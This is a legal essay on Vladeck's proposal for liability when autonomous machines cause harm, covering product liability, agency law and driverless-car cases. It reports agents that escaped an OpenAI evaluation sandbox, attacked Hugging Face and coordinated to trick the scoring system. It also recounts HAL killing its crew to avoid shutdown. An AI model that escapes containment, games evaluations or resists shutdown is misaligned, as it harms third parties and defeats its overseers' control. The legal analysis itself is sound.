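# David Vladeck on who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm

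## Vladeck's question and the cases existing law can answer

David C. Vladeck is an American lawyer and law professor who has written on who should pay when a machine that acts on its own injures someone. He holds a chair in civil procedure at Georgetown Law in Washington. According to his profile at Georgetown's O'Neill Institute, he spent more than 25 years at the Public Citizen Litigation Group, a public interest law firm, and directed it for the last ten. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. (His nephew Stephen Vladeck also teaches law at Georgetown; the essay on machines is David's.)

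In *Machines Without Principals*, written for a 2014 *Washington Law Review* symposium on artificial intelligence and the law, Vladeck (2014) considered what liability rules society should adopt for machines such as driverless cars. Google had by then been testing its cars on public roads for several years, with a person in the driver's seat who did little of the driving. Vladeck split the problem into two questions. The first is how product liability law applies when an autonomous machine hurts someone because of a human error in its design, manufacture or instructions. The second is what rule should apply when nobody can trace the harm to a human error.

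Vladeck thinks the question about human error is easy. He would have courts treat an autonomous machine like any other machine, though perhaps with a higher standard of care. He finds current law inadequate for untraceable harm and proposes that the makers pay without proof of fault or defect. His example is HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also concedes that such accidents may never happen. How often courts would need his new rule therefore depends on how many cases existing law can resolve.

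Vladeck is concerned with fully autonomous machines, which act without human direction and can take actions that their programming did not fix in advance. He excludes surgical robots and aircraft autopilots, which he regards as sophisticated tools. He also assumes that the person in the car plays no part in driving it. That is a large assumption, because the recent verdict and settlements against Tesla concern cars with a human at the wheel.

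### Product liability from the ground up

In an ordinary accident case, the injured person must prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. That rule worked badly for factory goods. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how judges changed it. In the nineteenth century, a buyer could generally sue only the seller with whom he had a contract. *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, let injured people sue the manufacturer without a contract. By the middle of the century, judges held manufacturers liable for defective products even when they had taken all reasonable care. The manufacturer could test the product and spread the losses through insurance or a slightly higher price, whereas the victim had little hope of proving what went wrong on an assembly line.

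Lawyers call this strict product liability. The word "strict" can mislead, because the plaintiff no longer has to prove carelessness but still has to prove a defect. Most disputes are about what counts as a defect.

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes an item differ from its maker's intended design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design, so every item built to that design shares it. An information defect is a failure to warn people about a danger or to teach them how to use the product safely. Manufacturing defects are the simplest to prove, because the court can compare the broken item with the maker's specification. Courts have no such standard for judging a design, so they have developed two tests to provide one.

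Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1965, an influential but non-binding summary of American law. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable harm at a justified cost. The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 adopted a demanding form of this test, which requires the plaintiff to present the alternative design. Sharkey reports that few courts accepted that requirement, though most now weigh risk against utility in some form. California uses both tests, but under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which Vladeck mentions in a footnote, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

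When nobody can say what was wrong with the product, courts may apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets them infer fault or defect from an accident of a kind that does not normally happen without one. Vladeck points out that the plaintiff must show that such failures ordinarily come from a defect, which is hard to do when the failure has happened only once.

### Mrs. Arnold and the driverless car

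Vladeck's main example starts from the accident in *Arnold v. Reuther*, a 1957 Louisiana Court of Appeal case. On a rainy afternoon in January 1954, Elfriede Arnold hurried off the sidewalk into Burgundy Street in New Orleans, holding a newspaper over her head. Henry Reuther had just turned in from Canal Street at about 15 miles an hour. Arnold and his car collided, and she was seriously injured. The court was not sure whether she ran into the car or it hit her.

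Her lawyers conceded that she had been careless but relied on the doctrine of last clear chance, under which a careless plaintiff can still recover if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the accident and missed it. By their calculation, an alert driver could have stopped with two or three feet to spare. A car at 15 miles an hour covers 22 feet in a second, so their argument depended on about a tenth of a second. The court refused to hold a driver to so small a margin. Judge Janvier wrote that a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and that the law must allow some time for a person to react.

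Vladeck imagines a driverless car in place of Reuther's. Reuther's excuse then disappears, since radar and a computer might well use that tenth of a second. Vladeck predicts that a court would no longer ask what a reasonable human would have done. It would ask whether the car performed as well as most other driverless cars can and met its manufacturer's specifications. Brookings' *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (2025), a commentary featured on Vladeck's Georgetown page, instead favors combining a reasonable-human-driver standard with product liability. Under the human standard alone, the maker of a driverless car that hit Mrs. Arnold would escape liability just as Reuther did, so she would have to rely on product liability.

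Vladeck gives two scenarios. In both, every part of the car works as its maker intended, and the car is travelling at a lawful speed, say 20 miles an hour.

In scenario one, the car's sensors could detect Mrs. Arnold at 15 feet, and the industry standard is that a car should avoid hitting anything it detects at 12 feet, by braking or steering. The car hit her despite having three feet more than the standard requires. She would probably win under either the consumer expectations test or the risk-utility test. Consumers can reasonably expect a car to meet its own industry's standard. Under the risk-utility test, she doesn't need to propose a safer design, because other manufacturers already sell cars that meet the 12-foot standard and have evidently found it worth the cost. The manufacturer could still raise defenses, but Vladeck expects the burden of proof to shift to it.

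In scenario two, the numbers are reversed, so the industry standard is 15 feet and the car's sensors detect her at 12. Most driverless cars, perhaps all, would have hit her.

Here the consumer expectations test could favor either side. Enthusiasts have promised so much from driverless cars, even an end to accidents, that jurors might decide buyers expect a car to stop for anyone who darts out, whatever the industry standard. A judge might overturn that verdict, because the California Supreme Court suggested in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that ordinary expectations are the wrong guide to complicated designs. Expectations also tend to follow what is on the market. If manufacturers advertise modestly, buyers will expect modest performance, even where a safer car would cost hardly any more. Vladeck thinks it is "a stretch" to suppose consumers already expect a car to stop that fast.

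Mrs. Arnold would also struggle under the risk-utility test. She would have to show that improving the car from 15 feet to 12 would prevent harm worth at least as much as the improvement costs. She would need an engineer to testify that the shorter distance is technically possible, and probably an economist to testify that the savings exceed the expense. The manufacturer's experts would reply that the car is already at the limit of what anyone can build. Following industry custom would not be enough to clear the manufacturer, because courts have accepted since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that an entire industry can lag behind. But evidence that a design was state of the art carries a lot of weight. Mrs. Arnold would also have to pay her experts without knowing whether she will recover anything.

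Vladeck calls the outcome uncertain. That seems right for most states, but in those that follow *Barker* the manufacturer would have to justify its design, so her position would be better than he suggests. The example also doesn't explain why the sensors detected her so late. If she stepped out only 12 feet ahead of the car, no manufacturer could have done more. If rival cars would have detected her at 15 feet, this car fell short of its competitors, and she again has a strong claim.

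The distances are illustrative. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d. From 20 miles an hour (29.3 feet per second) in 12 feet, that is about 36 feet per second squared, or 1.1 g. Ordinary tires on dry asphalt can brake at roughly 1 g, and the calculation leaves out the time the computer needs to recognize a pedestrian and the brakes need to engage. At 15 feet the figure is 0.9 g. Taken literally, these numbers would defeat Mrs. Arnold's claim in scenario two unless her engineer could show that the car should have swerved. At Reuther's actual 15 miles an hour, stopping in 12 feet would need only about 0.6 g, but the street was wet.

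Her case becomes much easier if a part failed. If a laser sensor stopped working before the accident and engineers find that it departs from its specification, she has a manufacturing defect and only needs to connect it to the collision. Some courts accept proof of a malfunction even when nobody can find a physical flaw, provided the owner used and maintained the part properly. Rival explanations can defeat such a claim. In *Ferguson v. Bombardier* (2007), over the crash of a military cargo plane, the plaintiffs had some evidence that the autopilot malfunctioned, but the court found it equally credible that bad loading by the crew and a gust of wind had caused the crash.

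Information defects matter less for a pedestrian than for an owner whose car sometimes returns control to the driver. Vladeck expects manufacturers to be responsible for teaching people how to stay alert in a car that mostly drives itself.

### Toyota and the missing cause

Vladeck uses Toyota to show that existing law can cope even when engineers cannot find the fault. The company had received more than 60,000 complaints that its cars accelerated without the driver doing anything. He reports that an exhaustive inquiry had found no specific defect, but that Toyota still settled a class action over the cars' lost value for $1.3 billion. It then moved to settle about 400 injury cases after an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million. In his account, the jurors applied *res ipsa loquitur* because the plaintiffs could not isolate the cause, but the car was more likely to be at fault than the driver.

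The Oklahoma trial record does not fit that description very well, because the plaintiffs named a cause. The case concerned a 2005 Camry that sped down a highway exit in September 2007 and hit an embankment, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines, had spent more than 20 months reading Toyota's source code in a guarded room. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a group sharply critical of Toyota, recounts his testimony that one software task, "Task X", had more likely than not stopped running. Task X controlled the throttle and many of the fail-safes meant to catch a runaway throttle. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that Toyota had not reached accepted practice for safety-critical software.

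The jury accepted at least the outline of this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013), it found that electronic defects had caused the acceleration and that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* lists claims of manufacturers' products liability and deceit.

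Toyota never agreed. Before the trial its spokeswoman, in a statement carried by Claims Journal (2013), denied that its electronics could cause unintended acceleration in any real-world situation. The company also pointed to a NASA study that had found no electronic flaw. Barr's answer, in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), was that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for. Vladeck's remark that Toyota "decided not to contest liability" is therefore too strong. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) records that the company had won three earlier jury trials and settled this one, before the jury could add punitive damages, while strongly disagreeing with the verdict. (The newspaper also puts the class settlement at $1.6 billion.)

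The idea of a missing cause probably came from a ruling that Vladeck quotes in his footnote, from a different Toyota case in federal court in California. The ruling directly supports his legal point, because the judge let the case go to a jury even though the plaintiff had not identified a precise software defect or any physical trace of one. The judge reasoned that the driver's testimony and the expert evidence could support an inference that the car was to blame.

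The Oklahoma case shows that an accident may seem inexplicable until a paid expert examines the code, which took 20 months in that case. Even then, Barr offered a probability rather than a recording of the failure, and the plaintiffs' lawyer gave much of the credit to a 150-foot skid mark showing that Bookout had been braking. Vladeck expects cars' own data to settle more of these disputes, and investigators can now sometimes answer the question that Toyota and its customers fought over. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver in a fatal Texas crash had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding the automated system. Better records of this kind would leave fewer accidents for Vladeck's new rule to cover.

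### Is software a product?

Product liability requires a product, and Vladeck was unsure whether computer code counts as one. He noted that courts had generally considered it a service, so buyers of faulty software had sued for breach of warranty, a claim about a broken promise in a sale. Those disputes were mostly between customers and suppliers, but software that steers a car can injure a stranger who never bought anything. The stranger can sue the car's manufacturer, since a car is plainly a product, but it is unclear whether she can also sue the company that wrote the code.

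American courts have since moved unevenly toward treating software as a product. In the ruling that now draws the most attention, a federal judge in Florida in May 2025 let most of a mother's claims proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge held that the app can be a product for such a claim. The holding covers harm from defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not harm from the ideas or expressions within it. One precedent the judge used was a 2022 Florida ruling that treated the Lyft app as a product after a pedestrian alleged that it had distracted the driver who hit him or her.

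The ruling decided only that the claims could go forward, and a trial judge's decision binds no other court. Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, finds that trial courts still reach inconsistent answers because they lack guidance from higher courts. Some judges have asked whether a whole platform is a product, while others examine it feature by feature. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, treats the Character.AI decision as confirmation that judges are extending the feature-by-feature approach from social media to AI systems.

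The judge's decision about Google may matter most for cars. The plaintiff accused Google of supplying technology and helping to build it into the app. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, sees implications for any company that provides a language model for someone else to integrate. By the same reasoning, a firm that supplies driving software to a carmaker could face a claim as the maker of a defective component. The victim would still have to show that the component was defective, which she cannot do when the accident is inexplicable.

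### A jury divides the blame

No entirely new liability regime has emerged for autonomous vehicles, as the tort scholar Gregory Keating observes in an interview with Puro (2026). Early writers on the technology assumed it would need one, but plaintiffs have sued under existing law.

The largest test so far of that law against Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but leaves the driver in charge, came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it while his Model S ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025), Tesla argued that the distracted driver was entirely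 at fault. In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee.

The verdict against Tesla was about $243 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026.

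Tesla has appealed, and the appeal raises almost the same question as scenario two, Mrs. Arnold's harder case, which is whether a jury may find a design defective for being no better than its competitors' designs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists a brief from July that urges the appeals court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages.

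Other cases settle before a court rules on whether the design was defective. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash that had prompted a federal defect investigation. Two months later, according to Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026), Tesla avoided a jury trial by settling another suit, over a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck. A settlement can compensate a family, but without a ruling on the design, the next plaintiff has to hire their own engineer and economist.

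## When a machine can no longer be treated as someone's agent

The jury in the Key Largo trial blamed both the driver and the manufacturer. The "machines without principals" of Vladeck's title are machines whose conduct can't be traced to a driver or a manufacturer. He uses the law of agency to explain how such a machine could exist. An agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control, and the principal is often legally responsible for what the agent does.

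### HAL and the employee on a frolic

Vladeck calls the machines of 2014 tools because an investigator could trace their decisions back to the design, programming and knowledge that people had put into them. Anyone who helped build such a machine or map out its decisions could therefore be responsible for the harm it does. He notes that nobody had argued that the da Vinci surgical robot was itself liable, despite a lot of litigation over it.

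However, principals aren't liable for everything their agents do. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs an employee commits within the job, so if a delivery driver runs someone over on the way to a customer, the company pays. The company usually doesn't pay if the driver runs someone over after taking the van to the beach for the weekend, which lawyers call a "frolic". The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the American rules, treats an act as outside the job when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

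Vladeck thinks a fully autonomous machine could also act against its makers' instructions, because of what it learns for itself. It would then no longer be an agent "under any conventional understanding of the law". Someone injured by an employee on a frolic can at least sue the employee. But a federal appeals court remarked in 1984, in a case about a robotic pitching machine, that "robots cannot be sued", though Vladeck adds that a court could still proceed against the machine as a piece of property. Unless the law makes the machine a legal person, the victim has no principal or agent to sue.

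Vladeck's example is HAL 9000, the film computer that runs most of a spaceship under the nominal command of two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole. They begin to doubt HAL and agree to shut it down if it turns out to be wrong about a failing antenna. HAL reads their lips, cuts Poole's oxygen hose during a spacewalk, turns off the life support of three sleeping crew members and refuses to let Bowman back on board. Vladeck imagines that Bowman returns to Earth and demands compensation for the four deaths. If a flaw in design or programming explains the killings, existing law would almost certainly make HAL's creators pay. He then supposes that the creators built in a rule against harming humans and that HAL taught itself to defy it, as an unforeseen by-product of its ability to think. In that case, HAL had stopped being anyone's agent before it killed anybody.

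Vladeck explains in two footnotes that a machine raises the problem if it can learn to act in ways its programming did not determine. It need not be much like HAL, because it does not have to be sentient or choose to break a rule. Many present-day systems can learn in this way, including driving software trained on examples.

The footnotes fit badly with the frolic analogy, though. Whether an employee is on a frolic depends largely on what the employee was trying to do. Software that has merely learned an unexpected response to a pedestrian has no purpose of its own that differs from its maker's. The analogy works only if the machine has its own aims, an assumption Vladeck says he doesn't need.

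Even HAL may still count as its principals' agent. It tells Bowman that the plan to disconnect it would jeopardize the mission, which was its principals' purpose. Under the *Restatement*, the only test is whether the conduct was meant to serve *any* purpose of the employer, so an employee who does something terrible to finish the job may still be acting within the scope of employment. Vladeck replies in effect that HAL also valued its own survival above human life, but HAL could have had both motives. In Arthur C. Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL broke down because officials had ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew.

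### The car that braked gently

Vladeck's second example is closer to an accident that a court might see. Mrs. Arnold again darts in front of a driverless car, which its designers have programmed to avoid hitting a human above all else. The car can turn sharply, which would probably spare her but send it into a brick wall, or it can brake hard, which might not stop it in time and might cause the car behind to hit it. The engineers intended it to brake and steer into the wall, because they had judged the car strong enough to protect the people inside.

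The car instead brakes gently, misses the wall, avoids a collision with the car behind, and hits and injures Mrs. Arnold. Vladeck suggests that intelligent machines may learn to adapt their instructions to circumstances nobody forecast, and may even absorb values other than those their makers tried to give them.

Vladeck thinks Mrs. Arnold would struggle to recover under any theory of defect. He rules out a manufacturing defect because the mechanical parts worked perfectly. The consumer expectations test is unlikely to help, since jurors have no settled idea of how a car should behave in such an unusual situation. Under the risk-utility test, she would probably have to propose a better design and find experts to defend it. She could not propose a return to human drivers, because they are more dangerous. The jurors may also decide that the car made a sensible choice.

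Vladeck dismisses the manufacturing defect too quickly. He says that the car was not "supposed" to do what it did, and nothing in his definition of a manufacturing defect limits it to mechanical parts. A manufacturer would answer that the specification for software is the code, and that this car ran the code the company shipped. That answer is good if every car of the model would have braked gently in the same spot, because the flaw then belongs to the design. It is weaker if this car kept learning after it left the factory and came to behave differently from the rest of the fleet. Such a car looks a lot like the Coca-Cola bottle with the hairline fracture, although Mrs. Arnold would still have to meet the usual requirement that the defect existed when the manufacturer sold the product.

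A design defect is the more natural claim. If a car can learn to get around its most important safety rule, its makers arguably should have built it differently. The engineers had already worked out what the car ought to do and judged it safe enough for the passengers, so Mrs. Arnold could propose, as an alternative design, a separate emergency brake that the learned software cannot override. Vladeck lists automatic braking among the features of ordinary cars. The manufacturer might reply that nobody knows how to make a learning system obey a rule in every situation, or that a crude override would cause other accidents. She would then need her engineer and her economist again, and Vladeck is right that many victims can't afford them. But this is a difficult design case, much like his scenario two, and it is not clear that design law cannot cover it.

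His description of the braking also changes. The car applies its brakes "gently" when he sets out the facts, but has taken "swift and decisive action" to minimize the harm to Mrs. Arnold when he explains why a jury might side with the manufacturer. The difference could decide the case. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 miles an hour with 12 feet left, as in his earlier example. If it brakes hard, at 0.8 g, it hits her at about 11 miles an hour. At 0.3 g, which is closer to gentle, it hits her at about 17, with roughly two and a half times the energy. An engineer could easily show a jury that difference. But if the car really did all it could for her, it is unclear that anything failed, and Vladeck would need a different reason for making its manufacturer pay.

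Investigators might also be able to explain the accident Vladeck describes, even though the car's designers did not foresee what it would do. If investigators showed that training had taught the car to put its passengers ahead of pedestrians, they would have traced the injury to the company that trained it.

Vladeck concedes that inexplicable accidents may prove to be "the null set", because courts are willing to infer a defect from a repeated failure. That inference is stronger for software than for most products. Thousands of cars may run the same program, so a dangerous fault in one is likely to appear in others, and engineers can often rerun the program on the recorded situation to see whether the failure recurs. The remaining inexplicable accidents would be those that happened once and that nobody could reproduce.

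### Whether the machine was ever an agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* also has a passage about computers, which contradicts the first step of Vladeck's agency argument. Under comment e to section 1.04, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can be neither a principal nor an agent. A malfunction, even one that the program's designer and user did not anticipate, has the same legal consequences as a malfunction in any other instrument. Under this rule, HAL was never an agent, so it could not have stopped being one. The comment is consistent with the *Restatement's* general definition of agency, which requires the agent's consent.

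Even then, the victim isn't always compensated. If the head of a hammer flies off and injures a passer-by, the carpenter is liable if he used it carelessly, and the manufacturer is liable if it was defective. Otherwise, the passer-by bears the loss. A court that treated the driverless car as an instrument would leave Mrs. Arnold in the same position once she had failed to prove fault or defect. Vladeck's practical problem is therefore just as serious if his account of agency is wrong, because it comes from the difficulty of proof.

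Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, takes the opposite approach and would treat AI systems as agents so that their principals have to pay. Lior, then a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, points out that comment e describes programs as they were "at present", in 2006, and argues that the rule should change with the technology. The AI system would have no rights or duties under this proposal. As with an employee who has no money, the victim would collect from the principal, who can buy insurance, supervise the system and decide how much to use it.

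Under Lior's scheme, an AI system can't go on the kind of frolic Vladeck describes. Courts have to decide which of a human employee's acts belong to the job because people have lives and interests outside work, whereas an AI system is at work whenever it is switched on. Lior sees its characteristic danger as "excessive loyalty", meaning that it may take bizarre or extreme measures to complete its task. One of the article's sources describes a simulated robot that, when asked to touch its left ear with its right hand, tried to move the hand through its own head. On this view, HAL was carrying out its mission too zealously, and whoever sent it to Jupiter would owe Bowman compensation.

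Lior defines the principal as whoever had the most control over the system, and a court would have to decide who that was case by case. When a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping mall's parking lot, the principal is probably the mall that sent it on patrol. If the robot's designer knew about the malfunction and had not updated the software, the designer may be a principal too. Several principals would be jointly and severally liable, so the child's family could collect the whole sum from any of them. The principal will more often be the company that designed or trained the system when that kind of system is new, and the owner or operator as these systems spread.

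Saying that a machine never leaves its job is simpler than looking for the moment when HAL left it. Lior's proposal also doesn't require proof that anyone made a mistake in building the machine. But under ordinary vicarious liability, the employer pays only if the employee did something wrongful, as one of the court decisions Lior quotes makes clear. To hold a principal liable for the gentle braking, a court would need a standard of good driving for cars and a finding that the car fell short of it. If jurors thought the braking was sensible, they would find no wrong for which the principal could be liable. Lior avoids this problem by treating the principal's liability as strict. That is a choice about who should bear the cost, much like Vladeck's, and the agency analogy doesn't settle it.

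### California, the FTC and the attack on Hugging Face

California has since passed a law that bears directly on the agency argument. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the section it added to the California Civil Code, 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". HAL's manufacturer therefore could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that HAL had acted on its own.

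The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section removes one defense but doesn't create a new ground for making anyone pay. A defendant can still raise every other defense and offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. The California Legislature clarified this by amendment shortly before passing the bill. In the gentle-braking case, the manufacturer could not tell the jury that the car was to blame, but it could still argue that the car had no defect and that nobody could have foreseen what it did. If Mrs. Arnold had no evidence to the contrary, she would lose. AB 316 therefore rules out the frolic defense but doesn't solve the problem Vladeck identified with accidents whose cause can't be proved.

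A much larger test came in July 2026, when software agents escaped their isolated environment during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ("Agent" is the industry's word for software that carries out tasks with little human direction, and doesn't imply legal agency.) Investigators from the AI evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had been coordinating without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents worked together for days to trick the evaluation's scoring system.

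These agents easily meet Vladeck's condition that their programming not determine every action in advance, since OpenAI had not told them to attack another company. But they don't resemble an employee on a frolic, and Lior's "excessive loyalty" describes them better, because they were trying to do well on the test OpenAI had set them.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, citing many human decisions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that the company tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, left out safeguards that it builds into its public products, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in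 which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Vladeck thinks a machine's unpredictability may separate its makers from the harm, but California, in its complaint, treats it as a reason to blame them. The state says that OpenAI knew its models behave unpredictably and can do destructive things "to complete their assigned tasks", and so should have contained them better. Negligence law has long required that a defendant generally have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. For example, a zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open can't escape liability by arguing that nobody could predict which visitor it would bite.

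No court has ruled on these allegations. California is also suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case may never decide what a company owes to the victim of such an attack. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is close to a defense of industry custom, which may help OpenAI but would not be enough to clear it. Vladeck's new rule would apply to the attack only if OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution, the agents had escaped anyway, and no one could find a defect in the system meant to contain them.

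Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, where Vladeck once ran the consumer protection bureau, rejects the idea that the software might be to blame. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson told a Reuters event in September 2026 that companies describe AI agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His remark agrees with comment e, but it covers the easy case, in which a machine does what it was told. OpenAI's agents did something that nobody had told them to do, and so did the car that braked gently. Ferguson's remarks also don't bind any court, although the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

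The same column describes a gap in the law that fits Vladeck's title better than his own examples do. Paul Ohm, a colleague of Vladeck's at Georgetown, agrees that AI agents do not act independently of their creators. But he told a Senate hearing that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to holding anyone liable for what the agents do. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gets into a computer. A court might conclude that OpenAI was careless about containing its agents and still find that no person intended the break-in, in which case nobody may have committed the offense. Vladeck sets criminal liability aside in a footnote, and negligence and product liability mostly don't require intent.

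## Strict liability shared by the makers, or borne by the machine

Suppose a driverless car fails and injures someone, and a court can't reasonably blame the car's design, its manufacture or any person. Vladeck wants courts to create a strict liability rule for these accidents that is "completely uncoupled from notions of fault". The makers would pay even though the victim has shown neither carelessness nor a defect. He calls this "court-compelled insurance", because the makers would in effect insure the public against failures that nobody can explain. Existing product liability law would still govern all other accidents.

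American courts already impose liability without fault for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Vladeck can't rely on that rule, because he expects driverless cars to be much safer than the cars they replace. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) that under the current *Restatement*, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous. Driverless cars would therefore also fall outside the rule as they became common.

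The proposal also differs from no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim on a compulsory policy and give up some or all of their right to sue. Vladeck would keep these cases in court. He adds that no-fault schemes have not worked as their backers hoped.

Vladeck describes his rule in two ways that don't quite match. Early in the essay, he suggests that courts should infer a defect from the accident itself, even against compelling evidence that there was none, and he calls this a restatement of *res ipsa loquitur*. Later he asks for "a true strict liability regime". The second description is more accurate, because a manufacturer can normally rebut an inference with good evidence but could not do so under his rule.

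### Why the makers should pay

Vladeck gives four reasons, starting with fairness to the victim. He thinks it is unjust to leave a loss on someone who did nothing wrong merely because no one can explain the failure. But American law does this more often than he implies. If a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian, the driver generally wasn't negligent and owes the pedestrian nothing. When an accident is inexplicable, the makers are blameless too, so the victim's innocence doesn't explain why the makers should bear the loss. Mrs. Arnold is also an awkward example, because she ran into the street without looking. In most states her carelessness would reduce her award even under ordinary strict product liability, and Vladeck doesn't say whether it would under his rule.

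His second reason, that the makers can spread the cost through their prices, is stronger, and it helped to justify strict product liability. If a fleet of a million cars had five inexplicable accidents a year, each costing $3 million, the total would be $15 per car per year, which a manufacturer could predict and insure once it had some years of records. However, the same reasoning would justify paying victims whose accidents are fully explained and involve no defect, such as a pedestrian who steps out three feet in front of a car, and Vladeck doesn't propose to pay them.

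Vladeck also expects strict liability to save money on lawyers and experts, and speculates that Toyota settled partly to avoid that expense. The saving depends on how courts decide which accidents qualify. If the victim had to prove that her accident was inexplicable, she would need the same engineers as before. A court could avoid this by making the manufacturer pay whether the cause was a defect or unknown. But the manufacturer could still argue that the car had not failed at all, and the court would then need a standard for how the car should have performed. The defect tests supply that standard, but they make these cases expensive.

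If lawsuits were cheaper, plaintiffs might also uncover less. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs who have to prove fault investigate a company's precautions and internal debates, and that these investigations have helped to start vehicle recalls. A lawyer who could win without finding a defect would have less reason to pay an expert to read Toyota's code for 20 months. Ramakrishnan doesn't consider this decisive, because it seems unfair to make an injured person with a good claim fund an investigation for everyone else's benefit. Plaintiffs seeking punitive damages would still look for wrongdoing.

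Finally, Vladeck argues that companies innovate more readily when they can predict their liability, but he gives no figures. Guerra and Pi (2024), in *Tort Law for Robots*, model accidents caused by automated technology and find that the best rule depends on how far the technology has spread. They favor a tailored negligence standard until everyone has adopted the technology. However, their model covers a technology's accidents in general, and Vladeck's rule would apply to very few of them.

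Strict liability could encourage or discourage safety research. A manufacturer that pays for unexplained accidents has a reason to find out what causes them. But the cause might be a design defect in every car of that model, and finding it could lead to a recall and punitive damages, so the manufacturer might prefer to keep paying for accidents it can't explain.

### Dividing the bill

The car's manufacturer is the obvious company to charge, since it sets the price and is usually the main defendant already. Vladeck thinks it would be unfair to charge the owner, who had nothing to do with the accident. But he concedes that if these accidents are rare enough, cheap compulsory insurance for owners may be simplest for everyone.

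Vladeck has two worries about making the manufacturer alone pay. Other companies may have made the parts most likely to fail without a trace, which are the driving software, the sensors and the computers. Those companies would also have less incentive to improve their products if they never shared the cost. Under current law, the manufacturer could recover money from a supplier only with evidence that the supplier's part was defective, and these cases leave no such evidence.

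The manufacturer could solve much of this problem with a supply contract that requires its suppliers to pay an agreed share of the cost of any unexplained accident. A large carmaker could probably insist on such a term, but a small one that depends on a single software company might not be able to.

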